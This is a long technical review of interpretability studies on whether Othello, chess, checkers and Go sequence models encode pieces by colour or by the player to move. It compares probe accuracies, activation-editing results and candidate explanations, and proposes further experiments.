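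Balogh and Jelasity's single colour probe did better than Davis and colleagues' probes after the last layer of a network of the same depth and width, so pooling the two players evidently didn't prevent a high score. But the difference in data could explain the gap. Davis and colleagues fitted each probe to only 120,000 positions, while Balogh and Jelasity's 50,000 games would contain about 3.5 million at the average game length in their Lichess set.

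In the preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis and colleagues also found that a probe for colour and piece type together was approximately the sum of two simpler probes. The weights for "white knight", for example, were close to the weights for "white" plus those for "knight". The model therefore seems to store a piece's side separately from its type. Because these probes are also confined to one phase, the "white" weights could equally represent "mine" or "theirs".

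The three studies differ in several ways besides their labels:

| | Karvonen | Balogh and Jelasity, Lichess model | Davis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation | "Nf3", one token per character | "g1f3", one token per square | "g1f3", one token per square |
| Network | 8 or 16 layers, 512 numbers per token | 12 layers, 768 numbers per token | 12 layers, 768 numbers per token |
| Parameters | 25 or 50 million | 86 million | not given |
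| Probe labels | mine and theirs | white and black | white and black |
| Turns in each probe | one player's | both players' | one phase of a move |
| Best or only layer read | 6 of 8, 12 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 and 8 of 12 |
| Games used for probes | 10,000 | 50,000 | 120,000, one position per phase |
| Squares correct | 99.1% and 99.6% | 97.0% | 95% |

The notation could affect how a network encodes the board. The move "g1f3" includes both squares, so a network can follow a piece by moving its label from one square to the other. "Nf3" gives only the destination, so the network needs the side to move and the current board to identify the knight. The gap between Karvonen's colour score and Balogh and Jelasity's may therefore reflect a difference between the models, not just between the probes.

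### Whether the models use the board that the probes read

Karvonen tested his probes by removing pieces from the model's internal board. He found a piece that the model was about to move, say a white pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's "my pawn on c2" direction from the residual stream. The text of the game stayed the same. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal with the pawn gone. These are the percentages of legal moves over 5,000 positions:

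| Model | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |

The left-hand column shows that the edit did more than discourage moves from c2. That alone could raise the right-hand column, even if the network did not treat the square as empty. In the 16-layer model, 92.0% of the edited moves were legal on the altered board but only 85.4% on the real one. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only because the piece had gone, such as moves by another piece to the vacated square.

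After Karvonen removed the c2 pawn, the probe's readings of the other pawns also became less distinct. When he adjusted the edit's strength separately for each move, he could find a setting that gave legal moves about 98% of the time, so part of the shortfall came from using the same strength for every move.

Davis and colleagues ran a similar test with nearly 500,000 edits. After the edit, the model gave 88.8% of its probability to tokens that fitted legal moves on the altered board, compared with 41.0% without an edit. As a control, they used a random vector of the same length, which left the model's most probable token unchanged in 98.75% of cases. The probe's direction left it unchanged in only 0.05%, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit and not just its size.

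In one example, the researchers changed several pieces at once. After 1.e4 d5, the model gave a 75.8% probability to capturing the d5 pawn. They then edited the model's internal board, moving Black's pawns from d5 and e7 to d7 and e5, which leaves White's e4 pawn with no legal move. The model now gave a 76% probability to moving the d2 pawn and almost none to moving the e4 pawn. Because they edited Black's pieces, the change in White's move can't come from suppressing the pawn White would have moved.

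Balogh and Jelasity reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that the board their probe reads has little causal role. In one of their tests, an opponent playing White tries to make the model play an illegal move or wrongly predict that the game is over. If the model relied on the probed board, White should do well by choosing moves that make the probe's board as wrong as possible. Against the Lichess model, this strategy succeeded in only about 6% of games, compared with 10.7% for random legal moves and about 39% for searching directly for moves likely to draw an illegal reply.

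Under the probe-based attack, only 19.3% of the model's illegal moves would have been legal on the board decoded by the probe. Errors in that decoded board therefore explain few of the illegal moves.

Their other test compares the small change to the last layer's activations that would most improve the next-token prediction with the one that would most improve the probe's prediction. If both predictions used the same information, the two changes should point in similar directions. For the Lichess model they were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.034.

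These results are compatible with the edits because they concern a different part of the network. Karvonen also edited the 8-layer model one layer at a time. From the first layer to the last, the percentages of legal moves on the altered board were 7.7, 23.0, 47.6, 73.4, 85.5, 77.2, 56.8 and 42.5. Editing the last layer thus gave almost the same result as no edit, which gave 41.0%. In the preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, edits likewise worked best between layers 3 and 7 and less well in later layers, where the network has already used the board.

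So a network can use its board in the middle layers to choose a move and still carry a readable copy to the last layer, where changing it makes little difference. In that case, you would expect the right angle between the two directions. The failed attack is stronger evidence that the network doesn't use the last-layer board, but it doesn't show that the network doesn't use the middle-layer one. The probe may be wrong about squares that don't affect the reply, or it may misread a board that earlier layers represented correctly.

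The evidence does not settle whether chess models encode pieces by colour or by ownership. Editing the directions used by Karvonen and by Davis and colleagues changes the models' moves, but those directions come from probes that cannot distinguish colour from ownership. Balogh and Jelasity's probe can read colour on both players' turns, but nobody has shown that editing along its directions changes the model's moves.

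### Which way round the board is

A chess model could encode pieces as "mine" and "theirs" without flipping the board. AlphaZero's input encodes pieces this way and also flips the board, and some transformers receive a flipped board too. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that takes a token for each of the 64 squares and flips the board with the side to move. Chess-GPT instead reads text in which a square such as e4 has the same name on both players' turns, and it has to use the same names in the moves it writes. If its middle layers flipped the board for Black, later layers would have to flip it back.

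Karvonen used separate probes for White's and Black's turns, so high accuracy on fixed squares does not show whether the network keeps the squares fixed or flips the board when Black is to move. If the network used the same direction for White's knight on f3 and Black's knight on f6, the White probe for f3 and the Black probe for f6 would both learn that direction and score well.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* gives one hint that a chess model encodes the board from the perspective of the player to move. A feature in one of the paper's sparse autoencoders was active for a black knight on e7 with White to move and for a white knight on e2 with Black to move. The paper suggests that the feature represents an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank, seen from a "mirrored perspective".

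If that reading is right, the network reflects the board top to bottom, as Leela Chess Zero does. AlphaZero's rotation would match e7 with d2. But this is only one feature, and the researchers interpreted it by looking at the positions where it was most active. Knights on e2 and e7 also have similar roles in their sides' development, so a feature for that pattern could respond to both even if the network doesn't flip the rest of the board.

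### An experiment that would decide between the codes

Hazineh and colleagues fitted probes with both sets of labels to the same Othello network at every layer, and their method could be repeated for chess. The easiest place to start is Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model, which is public. Every ordinary move in its input ends with a square token, so the punctuation is the same on both players' turns. A researcher would keep Balogh and Jelasity's positions from both players' turns and fit new probes with the labels swapped on Black's turns.

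To test board orientation as well, the experiment needs more than two sets of labels. Take the direction that represents a white rook on e5 when White is to move. Each possible code predicts a different meaning for the same direction when Black is to move:

| Code | Meaning on Black's turn |
|---|---|
| Colour, squares fixed | white rook on e5 |
| Ownership, squares fixed | black rook on e5 |
| Ownership, board mirrored top to bottom | black rook on e4 |
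| Ownership, board rotated 180 degrees | black rook on d4 |

One pooled probe for each row, fitted to the same positions, would show which labels can be read with a single set of directions. The middle layers matter most because edits work best there. The scores should exclude empty squares and be reported separately for squares where both players often have the same type of piece, because a probe cannot guess the colour from location on those squares.

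Chess also allows a test with two almost identical games. After 1.e4 e5 White is to move, and after 1.e3 e5 2.e4 the pieces stand on the same squares but Black is to move. A colour code should give the same labels for both positions, while an ownership code on fixed squares should swap the labels of all 32 pieces. The different move sequences would add some noise, but Davis and colleagues found that their model's activations grow more similar in later layers when different games reach the same arrangement of pieces.

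If both colour and ownership were readable, edits could show which one the model uses. A researcher could take the "white rook on e5" direction from White's turns and subtract it on Black's turn, in a position where Black has a rook on e5 and the model is about to move it. The model should stop moving the rook if the direction stands for "my rook", but its move should stay largely the same if the direction stands for "white rook".

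## Checkers, Go, altered Othello rules and other architectures

Outside Othello-GPT and its close copies, researchers have mostly adopted the mine/theirs encoding from earlier work without comparing it with a black/white one. In some games, a good score for mine/theirs also partly reflects where the pieces usually stand.

### Checkers: half the board comes free

Checkers players move diagonally on the 32 dark squares and capture by jumping over an opposing piece. A player with no legal move loses, so nobody passes and the number of moves played always shows whose turn it is. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained transformers to predict the next character in game records such as "1. 10-15 22-18 2. 15x22 25x18", where the numbers name squares and "x" marks a capture. They used 22,607 human games and, separately, 16 million random ones.

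They took the labels mine, yours and empty from Nanda and colleagues and fitted no probe for black and white. These are the best linear scores on the 32 squares, in per cent, with the share of sampled games that were legal throughout:

| Network | Best probe score | Random weights, same layer | Fully legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, random games | 87.2 | 75.6 | very few |
| 8 layers, human games | 86.6 | 75.6 | 100 |
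| 4 layers, human games | 80.0 | 76.1 | 100 |
| 2 layers, human games | 79.2 | 76.4 | 93 |
| 1 layer, human games | 72.6 | 76.1 | 0 |

Even the best probe gets about four squares wrong per board. Its score is 48% of the way from the random network's score to a perfect one. Probing the one-layer network gives worse results than probing the random network, whereas Hazineh and colleagues could easily read ownership from a one-layer Othello network.

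The random networks score so well partly because of where the pieces start. The first player's pieces begin on squares 1 to 12 and the second player's on 21 to 32. Joshi and colleagues read the activations at the period before the first player's move and at the space before the second player's, so the current character shows whose turn it is. A probe for square 1 can output "mine" at a period and "theirs" at a space, and be right until the piece leaves. In the equation c = r × p, the colour c hardly varies on such a square, so the ownership r is just p or −p. Only squares that both players' pieces visit can distinguish the two codes, and the paper doesn't report a separate score for them.

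The paper describes one probe per square and layer, so each probe apparently uses the same weights for both players' turns. That would make these the pooled ownership probes that Karvonen did not report for chess, with the same complication that the two players' turns end in different characters. The paper is also inconsistent about which colour moves first, but swapping "mine" and "theirs" throughout would not change the scores.

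The four-layer network in the last column of the table is harder to explain. Its sampled games were all legal, yet its probe beat random weights by only four points. The network may encode the board in a form that these probes miss, with colour an obvious candidate, or it may have memorised games. Training ran for 600,000 steps of 100 sequences each, roughly 2,700 passes through the human games, and Joshi and colleagues report no check for copying. A much higher score from a colour probe on the same activations would favour the first explanation.

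The network trained on random games was shown each game only about four times, so it had little chance to memorise them. It has the best probe score but almost never produces a legal game. Joshi and colleagues did not edit any network's activations, and they call their measure a weak signal.

### Othello with different rules

*MetaOthello* uses variants of Othello played on the same board. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two end discs of a bracketed line. In DelFlank, the game starts with the discs spread out, a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs, and bracketed discs leave the board instead of flipping. A third variant, Iago, keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

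Suppose White has discs on b4, c4 and d4, Black has one on e4, and Black plays a4. (For the move to be legal in DelFlank, Black also needs a disc beside a4, say on a5.) The same move then leads to three different sets of labels:

| Square | Before, Black to move | Ordinary Othello, White to move | NoMidFlip, White to move | DelFlank, White to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a4 | empty | theirs | theirs | theirs |
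| b4 | theirs | theirs | theirs | empty |
| c4 | theirs | theirs | mine | empty |
| d4 | theirs | theirs | theirs | empty |
| e4 | mine | theirs | theirs | theirs |

The networks have the same eight-layer design as Othello-GPT. Each trained on 20 million games of one variant or 40 million split equally between two. Every network scores above 0.98 at predicting moves, on a scale where 0 means guessing evenly among all moves and 1 means matching the true probabilities. A skip symbol keeps the labels correct after a pass.

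Linear probes accurately distinguished mine, yours and empty in every variant, though less accurately in early layers and in networks trained on two games. Nobody fitted colour probes to the same activations, and the study trained each network only once.

The edits give better evidence than the probe scores. The researchers edited discs at every layer, using the same method as Nanda and colleagues. In networks that had learned two games, directions fitted to ordinary Othello changed the predicted moves in the other game nearly as well as that game's own directions. This held even for DelFlank, where the two sets of directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.67.

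The Iago results also suggest that the network uses the same kind of encoding, ownership or colour, for both games. Iago's directions look unrelated to those of ordinary Othello at first, with a similarity of 0.03, but rotating one whole set raises the similarity to 0.98. Rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to bring even shuffled directions to 0.68, so a test on the activations themselves is more convincing. The researchers fed the network ordinary games, applied one fixed rotation after any of the first seven layers, and got nearly perfect predictions for Iago. Converting between colour and ownership requires multiplying every disc's colour by the side to move, which no rotation or other linear operation can do. If the network had used ownership for one game and colour for the other, a single rotation should not have worked on both players' turns.

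A network trained on both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip sometimes has to allow for two possible owners of the same disc, because the moves so far may fit both games. After the a4 move in the example, c4 is theirs under one set of rules and mine under the other. The "empty" directions for the two games are nearly identical. The directions for owners differ most on the squares where the two sets of rules most often give a disc different owners. By the last layer, the probability of different owners explains 95% of the variation in how far apart the two games' directions are.

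The fourth layer's feed-forward network writes a signal on the disputed discs and almost none on the others, and one attention head in the fifth layer passes it on. Steering this path changed which game's rules the predictions followed. Among moves legal in only one of the games, ordinary Othello's share of the probability went from 0.48 to 0.68 when the path was steered in one direction and to 0.01 when it was steered in the other.

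The network trained on both ordinary Othello and DelFlank mostly encodes only the ordinary board when a move sequence fits both games. Such sequences are rare, since only about 19 in 20 million random DelFlank games are still legal in ordinary Othello by move 10. On these sequences, a fifth-layer probe for the ordinary board is right on about 99% of squares, and a probe for the DelFlank board on about 67%. Steering the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77.4%.

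All of these rules treat Black and White alike, so tracking colour would not help the network in any of the variants. It would help in a variant where, for instance, only Black's bracketed discs leave the board.

Baldwin kept the rules but changed how the players choose moves. He generated 5 million games, picking a corner of the board for each one, and had the players take the legal move closest to that corner four times out of five. A network trained on these games made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and 98.6% of the time on ordinary random games. Linear board probes remained accurate and edits to single discs still worked, so the result does not require evenly random play. But Baldwin used only relative labels, and colour is still irrelevant because both players share the same preference. His games are also quite different from the championship games on which Li and colleagues trained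 their weaker network.

### Go records that name the colour

DelFlank is the closest of these variants to Go. A piece keeps its colour until the opponent captures it and it leaves the board. Its ownership label changes every turn, yet the DelFlank networks represent ownership linearly. The relative code therefore also occurs in a game where discs don't flip.

Go models that learn from game records start with more information than Othello-GPT, because the records include the colour of each move. In *The Go Transformer*, Ciolino, Kalin and Noever (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2, a general language model from OpenAI, on 56,638 championship games in Smart Game Format (SGF). SGF writes an opening pair of moves as ";B[qd];W[pp]", where the capital letter gives the colour and the two small letters give the point on the board.

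That capital letter gives the model most of the information that an Othello network has to work out. The letter beside a move remains the stone's colour until the stone is captured. The model also writes "B" or "W" before the next point, so the text shows which side is to move. An unrecorded pass would not mislead the model, since two black moves in a row would reveal it. To represent stones as mine and theirs, the model would have to multiply each stone's colour by the colour of the side to move.

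Ciolino and colleagues judged the model by its play and did not probe it. The model generated up to about 170 moves at a time, and the first 30 to 50 were usually coherent. It alternated the colours, stayed on the board, avoided points it had already played, and opened near the corners as strong players do, whereas random play drifted to the edges. A model can do all of this without representing who owns each stone. To avoid an occupied point, for example, it only has to track which points have been played.

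The evidence from Go therefore concerns labels that people supply, which are mine and theirs in the input planes of engines and black and white in SGF records. A probe of a model trained on SGF records would be a good test, because the model's input already uses colour labels. If mine and theirs were easier to read from its middle layers than black and white, that would show that the model had replaced the colour labels with mine and theirs.

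### Other language models, and networks that carry a state

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Unlike Othello-GPT, three of these (T5, Flan-T5 and Bart) have one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and high similarity between the board features that different models learned.

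Yuan and Søgaard compare the models' representations with one another and fit no probe for individual squares, either as mine and theirs or as black and white. Two models can resemble each other because both use ownership or because both use colour. *MetaOthello* cites Yuan and Søgaard as showing that the Othello finding replicates across architectures. That is fair for the claim that many kinds of model learn something about the board, but the comparison doesn't show which of the two codes they use.

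All seven models are transformers, which can look back at every earlier move. *State-space networks* such as Mamba work differently. As *ChessMamba*, the description of a small chess engine, explains, each layer keeps a compact hidden state and updates it one move at a time, and the current move determines how much to forget and what to write. In simplified form, each stored number follows

hₜ = aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

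where aₜ is the share of the old value that the layer keeps and bₜ is what it adds. Mamba normally keeps aₜ between 0 and 1.

This makes a relative code awkward to store. Suppose h is +1 for a disc of mine. When the turn passes, h should become −1 even if the disc is untouched. Multiplying by aₜ can shrink h but never change its sign, so bₜ would have to make the change, and the layer computes bₜ without using its stored value. A colour label stays the same when the turn passes, so it only needs aₜ to stay close to 1. The layer could still output ownership by multiplying the stored colour by the side to move whenever it reads its state. A probe might then find colour in the stored state and ownership in the output.

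*Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess* compares a Mamba model with a transformer of the same size, about 50 million parameters, trained on the same Lichess games. Mamba won 74.9% of its games against a weak version of Leela Chess Zero, and the transformer won 71.2%. The project's linear probes are trained to predict Leela's evaluation of the position, the change in that evaluation after Mamba's latest move, and the balance of material. A readable material balance suggests that the model keeps track of the pieces, but none of the probes predicts what is on a given square.

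White won every training game, so colour in this data also indicates which player will play better. The network can use that information, which random Othello games do not provide. Othello would allow a cleaner comparison of the stored state with the output, because linear colour and ownership scores differ so widely there. The chess project drew on an Othello model, alxndrTL's othello_mamba, when choosing its configuration.

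### The studies side by side

In the table, "compared" means the researchers fitted both relative and colour labels to the same activations, pooling both players' turns. "Assumed" means they used relative labels without testing colour. Percentages are the share of squares that the best linear probe classified correctly, unless otherwise noted.

| Game | Study | Network and input | Labels probed | Result |
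|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Li and colleagues | transformer, list of moves | colour only | 79.6%; nonlinear probe 98.3% |
| Othello | Nanda and colleagues | the same network | **compared** | ownership 99.6%, colour 75.0% |
| Othello | Hazineh and colleagues | new transformers, list of moves | **compared** | ownership 99.5%, colour 75.8% |
| Othello | Baldwin | transformer, moves and passes | relative, **assumed** | over 97%; edits change the predicted moves |
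| Othello variants | *MetaOthello* | transformers, moves and passes | relative, **assumed** | accurate probes; edits carry over between games |
| Othello | Yuan and Søgaard | seven language models, list of moves | neither | similar board features across models |
| Checkers | Joshi and colleagues | transformers, text of the game | relative, **assumed** | 87.2%, against 75.6% with random weights |
| Chess | Karvonen | transformers, text of the game | relative on one player's turns at a time; colour on both | 99.6%; colour 86% |
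| Chess | Balogh and Jelasity | transformer, squares of each move | colour only | 97.0% |
| Chess | Davis and colleagues | transformer, squares of each move | colour, one phase of a move at a time | 95% |
| Chess | *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess* | state-space network, text of the game | neither | probes for material and evaluation only |
| Chess | McGrath and colleagues | AlphaZero, current and past positions | relative concepts | input already in the relative code |
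| Go | Ciolino and colleagues | GPT-2, moves with colours | none | judged by its play |

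## Why a network would learn the relative code: the explanations compared

Othello-GPT is trained only to predict moves, so nothing in its training requires it to store ownership rather than colour. The usual explanations are the symmetry of the rules, the way attention works, or what the network has to predict. A sceptic could add that the code is partly a product of the labels researchers try. No published experiment distinguishes between these explanations. Nanda and colleagues also leave open the broader question of why networks represent features linearly. They suggest only that a neuron can easily pick out any set of linear features by matrix multiplication. The counts, derivations and predictions in this comparison are inferences, not published results, unless an author is named.

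### One legality test for both players

In Othello, if you change the colour of every disc, Black's legal moves become White's. Nanda gives this as a reason why "mine" and "theirs" suit the network better than black and white. Hazineh and colleagues make the same argument from the rules, and Karvonen guesses that a chess model reuses one "program" for both players.

The saving shows up in a single line of squares. Suppose C1 is empty, D2 is theirs and E3 is mine, so the player to move can play C1. Let e, t and m each be 1 if the corresponding statement is true and 0 if it is false. One neuron can detect the line on either player's turn:

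ReLU(e + t + m − 2)

Its output is 1 if all three statements are true and 0 otherwise. With colours, the network needs two neurons, each switched on by the side to move:

ReLU(e + [D2 white] + [E3 black] + [Black to move] − 3)

ReLU(e + [D2 black] + [E3 white] + [White to move] − 3)

A single neuron that reads colours cannot detect when this line makes C1 legal for both Black and White. Write the colours of D2 and E3 as c₁ and c₂ (+1 for black, −1 for white) and the side to move as p (+1 for Black). With C1 empty, the neuron computes s = a·c₁ + b·c₂ + g·p + d and fires when s is positive. The two legal cases are (c₁, c₂, p) = (−1, +1, +1) and (+1, −1, −1). The average of s over these cases is d, so d must be positive if the neuron is to fire in both. But if D2 is mine and E3 is theirs, the two cases are (+1, −1, +1) and (−1, +1, −1), and the average of s is again d. The neuron therefore fires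 in at least one of these cases, although the line does not make C1 legal in either.

The board has 960 lines that could make a move legal, counting every starting square outside the centre, every direction and every length. The relative code needs 960 detectors and the absolute code needs 1,920. Each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons, so the difference could matter, although one neuron may detect several lines and several neurons may share the detection of one line.

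A network could also store colours and convert them to ownership just before it computes legal moves. The conversion needs at most two hidden units per square, or 128 for the board, far fewer than 960 extra detectors. The legality argument therefore explains why ownership should be available where the network chooses moves, but not why colour should be missing from earlier layers.

Flips fill part of that gap, because a disc that has just flipped is always "theirs" for the next player. A rule that shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" after a move to A4 works for both players' moves, whereas a colour version would need one rule for Black's moves and another for White's. The relative code saves the network this second rule as soon as it starts to calculate flips.

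### What symmetry implies, and what it leaves open

The argument has a general form. Write the board as a list b of 64 numbers, with +1 for a black disc, −1 for a white disc and 0 for an empty square. Let L(b, p) be the set of legal moves. Swapping all the colours and the side to move leaves this set unchanged:

L(−b, −p) = L(b, p)

If Black is to move, p·b = b. If White is to move, p·b = −b, and the symmetry gives L(b, −1) = L(−b, +1). In both cases,

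L(b, p) = L(p·b, +1).

The list p·b is the relative board. A network that has it can compute the legal moves without any information about which player is which colour or whose turn it is. The equation shows that the relative code is sufficient for this, but not that training will produce it.

Othello-GPT also can't learn the symmetry by comparing whole boards. Every move adds one disc, so in a game without passes the number of discs determines who moves next. A board and its colour-reversed twin have the same number of discs but different players to move, so games without passes never produce both. The network has to learn the symmetry from small patterns, such as the three-square line, which occur on both players' turns. A relative detector can learn from all of these examples, while each absolute detector can learn only from one player's turns. If this advantage matters, the relative code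 should appear early in training and be especially useful when games are scarce. Probing saved copies of a network from different stages of training would test whether the code appears early.

Singh and colleagues provide the best evidence that single detectors work for both players. They replaced neurons with decision trees that had no input for whose turn it was, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Performance dropped sharply when they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values. They replaced only neurons that the trees predicted well, so the result does not cover the whole network.

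Counting one detector per line is a simplification, even for a neuron that seems to fit that description. Nanda examined a neuron that responds to "C1 empty, D2 theirs, E3 mine". Nearly all its strong activations came from positions with this line, but some positions with the line produced negative activations, so the neuron evidently depends on something else as well.

### How much of the saving survives in chess and checkers

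In chess, relabelling the pieces without turning the board keeps most of the saving for legal moves. A knight, bishop, rook, queen or king moves in the same way for both players. Pawns move in opposite directions, and the two players castle on different ranks. This table counts the combinations of piece, starting square and destination on an otherwise empty board, adding pawn captures and counting each promotion move once:

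| Moves | Colours | Ownership, squares fixed | Ownership, board mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, bishop, rook, queen and king | 7,336 | 3,668 | 3,668 |
| Pawn | 280 | 280 | 140 |
| Castling | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 7,620 | 3,952 | 3,810 |

Relabelling alone achieves 96% of the reduction from relabelling and mirroring together. But the count treats all moves as equally common. In real games, White often has a knight on f3 and Black one on f6. A detector for "my knight can go from f3 to g5" therefore mainly helps to predict White's moves. On a mirrored board, the same detector also covers Black's move from f6 to g4.

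Karvonen's chess model has to predict which legal move a person would choose, so most of the benefit of sharing one program between White and Black may depend on turning the board. His "one program" argument therefore explains the relative code less fully in chess than the corresponding argument does in Othello, unless the model also turns its internal board.

In checkers, the two players share even fewer rules on fixed squares. An ordinary piece moves only forwards, so from square 15 one player can move to 18 or 19 and the other to 10 or 11. Calling both pieces "mine" reduces the number of rules only for kings, which move both ways. If symmetric rules are the main reason for the relative code, networks should prefer it less strongly in checkers than in Othello. The checkers probes did score poorly, but without a colour probe on the same activations for comparison, the low scores could have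 other causes.

Differences in how White and Black play reduce what a network can share between the two players, but they do not make colour the better label either. Davis and colleagues thought these differences made relative labels unsuitable for chess, but a network can store ownership and the side to move separately. Together these contain as much information as the colours and the side to move, so the network can apply one strategy to its relative board when White is to move and another when Black is.

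### Attention can select one player's moves

Once an attention head in the first layer can tell odd moves from even ones, it can collect the discs placed by the player to move or by the opponent. The latest disc is even easier to label, because it always belongs to the opponent. The network can label it "theirs" from its token alone, but also needs the move's parity to work out its colour. On this account, the relative code is common because the architecture makes it easy to compute.

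Nanda and colleagues take the alternating heads as a further sign that the network computes the board in terms of mine and yours. Hazineh and colleagues say the heads "support" the relative representation. Neither group argues that the heads are the reason for it, and there is a good objection to that stronger claim.

A head could select Black's moves just as easily. If pₛ is +1 for an odd-numbered earlier move and −1 for an even-numbered one, the attention score

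score = β·pₛ

always favours odd moves, whoever is to move now. A head for the player to move needs the more complicated score −β·pₜ·pₛ, which depends on the current turn as well. So attention can supply the colour of the player who placed a disc at least as cheaply as it can supply relative ownership. The heads show how the network obtains ownership, but they don't explain why it selects "mine" and "theirs" instead of Black and White.

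Editing the ownership labels in the one-layer Othello network did not change its moves, but this does not establish that the labels were only a by-product, which would support the attention account. The edit came after the network's only layer, when all that remained was the final conversion into move scores, so it could not show whether the neurons inside that layer had used ownership.

Hazineh and colleagues also tested a network with four layers and one attention head per layer. It responded to edits much as their full eight-layer network did. A network can therefore develop a relative code that affects its moves without separate "mine" and "theirs" heads in the same layer.

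This account makes a clearer prediction about networks without attention. If minimising computation matters most, a state-space model should store colour, because storing ownership would mean reversing every label each turn. The symmetry of the rules would still be a reason to convert colour to ownership before looking for legal moves. Finding colour in the stored state and ownership in the output would fit both accounts, while finding ownership in the stored state would count against the attention account. Researchers have not yet made this comparison.

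### The network predicts only the next player's move

The training target is another reason to encode the board from the perspective of the player to move. At each token, the loss is −log P(next move), so it depends only on how well the network predicts the current player's move. Nanda emphasises that Othello-GPT plays both Black's and White's moves, and Hazineh and colleagues likewise say that it alternates between acting as the two players. Labelling each piece as the current player's or the opponent's fits this task whichever colour is moving.

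The match is less exact than it looks, because a transformer can use activations from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Training therefore adjusts the activations on Black's turn to help predict both Black's move and White's next move. The target at that token directly favors encoding the board from Black's perspective, but it does not rule out encoding it from White's.

Changing the training target can affect the code. Balogh and Jelasity showed this with chess models trained to predict the coloured board, but they did not test whether these models also kept an ownership code.

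A more direct test would be to train an Othello network on complete games but count only White's moves in the loss. On White's turns, "mine" means white, so the two codes coincide. Predictions on Black's turns would not affect the loss, so the network's activations there would matter only if they helped with White's later moves. If the training target is the main reason for the relative code, the network should keep White's point of view throughout, with "mine" always meaning white. A single linear colour probe should then work on both players' turns, and a single ownership probe should fail.

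The other accounts make different predictions. Attention can still use parity to separate the two players' moves, so the attention account doesn't predict that the relative code will disappear. Using the same legality test for both players no longer helps, because the network only has to find legal moves for White. But both players' moves still flip discs, so the relative code could remain in the layers that calculate flips.

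### Is the code in the network or in the labels?

A sceptic can point out that a suitable probe can recover colour from any network that encodes ownership and the side to move, since c = r × p. The nonlinear colour probe was almost as accurate as the linear ownership probe. On this view, saying that the network uses "mine" and "theirs" partly reflects a preference for linear probes.

The history of the labels supports some of this scepticism. Li and colleagues chose to probe for the coloured board because a program can easily calculate it from the moves. Nanda first described his alternative as the colours of the "next" and "previous" player, and realised only later, thanks to Chris Olah, that "my" and "their" was a cleaner description. Both of Nanda's descriptions divide the discs in the same way, so the evidence for a relative code is not evidence that the network has any notion of itself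 as a player.

But there is a reason to prefer linear probes, because a neuron in the next layer can use an ownership direction immediately, while colour requires an extra nonlinear step. The edits confirm that the network uses the ownership directions.

Nanda also found his first clue before fitting any probe. He took the first 30 moves of a game and changed the last one from H1 to G1, which made C1 illegal. When he ran the network on the changed game, restoring just one neuron's original activation recovered 75% of the effect on C1's score. The neuron's pattern made sense only when he reversed the colours on alternate turns. Since he had not selected the neuron for matching an ownership label, the relative pattern cannot be purely a product of the probe.

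These replies are limited because successful edits alone do not show which code a network uses. Gradient descent with colour labels worked about as well, and there is still no matching edit with a pooled colour direction.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* uses factored probes and ordinary linear probes, which describe the board in different ways, yet edits with either kind work almost perfectly. At full size, the factored probe is just another way of writing the linear ones. The paper also notes that researchers must know in advance what structure to look for. So although mine, theirs and empty are much better labels than black, white and empty for Othello-GPT, another set that nobody has tried might describe its computation better still.

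### Whether networks also store products of features

Given the sceptic's equation, a network that stores r and p might also give their product, c, a direction of its own. The online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes a similar result in the language model Llama 2 13B, where linear probes could read the exclusive or of apparently unrelated features, such as whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not".

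One commenter suggests that this happens through interference: if the network computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present, a probe can use that difference to recover their exclusive or. Others argue that useful features should be more *salient* than accidental combinations, meaning that activations vary more along their directions. The evidence in the discussion is mixed. One participant tried a similar test on another model and got above 90% for the separate features but at most 75% for their exclusive or. A rule that computes an ordinary "or" can also reach 75%, so that score is not evidence of a separate direction for the exclusive or.

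The same commenter who proposed interference suggested looking at a small algorithmic task in which the network has no reason to learn the exclusive or. Othello-GPT is close to that experiment. The legal moves depend only on the relative board, so a network that has ownership does not need colour. Linear probes can read ownership and, in Baldwin's version of the network, the side to move, but they do poorly on colour. Networks therefore do not automatically make every product of two linear features easy for a linear probe to read.

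Another comment suggests a possible reason, which is that accidental combinations might disappear when a network predicts almost perfectly, unless they have a clear use. That fits Othello-GPT, whose most likely move is almost always legal. Limited space could also make a second code less likely. Nanda estimates that the relative board takes two dimensions per square, or 128 of the 512 in the residual stream. Adding a separate colour direction for each square would raise this to 192, although networks can save space by letting directions overlap.

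Accidental by-products matter more in chess, where Balogh and Jelasity's linear colour probe did well. Their model might use colour, or it might use ownership and produce a readable colour signal as a by-product. Comparing how much the activations vary along the colour and ownership directions would give a first indication of which it uses, and editing them in the middle layers would give better evidence.

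### Experiments that would separate the explanations

All the Othello variants studied so far treat the two players alike and train the network to predict both players' moves. They therefore cannot separate the main explanations. Three changes to the experiment would, if researchers fitted both colour and ownership probes to both players' turns:

| Change | Symmetric rules predict | Cheap attention predicts | Training target predicts |
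|---|---|---|---|
| Give Black and White different rules for legal moves and flips | little preference for either code | ownership | ownership |
| Count only White's moves in the training loss | ownership mainly where the network calculates flips | ownership | colour |
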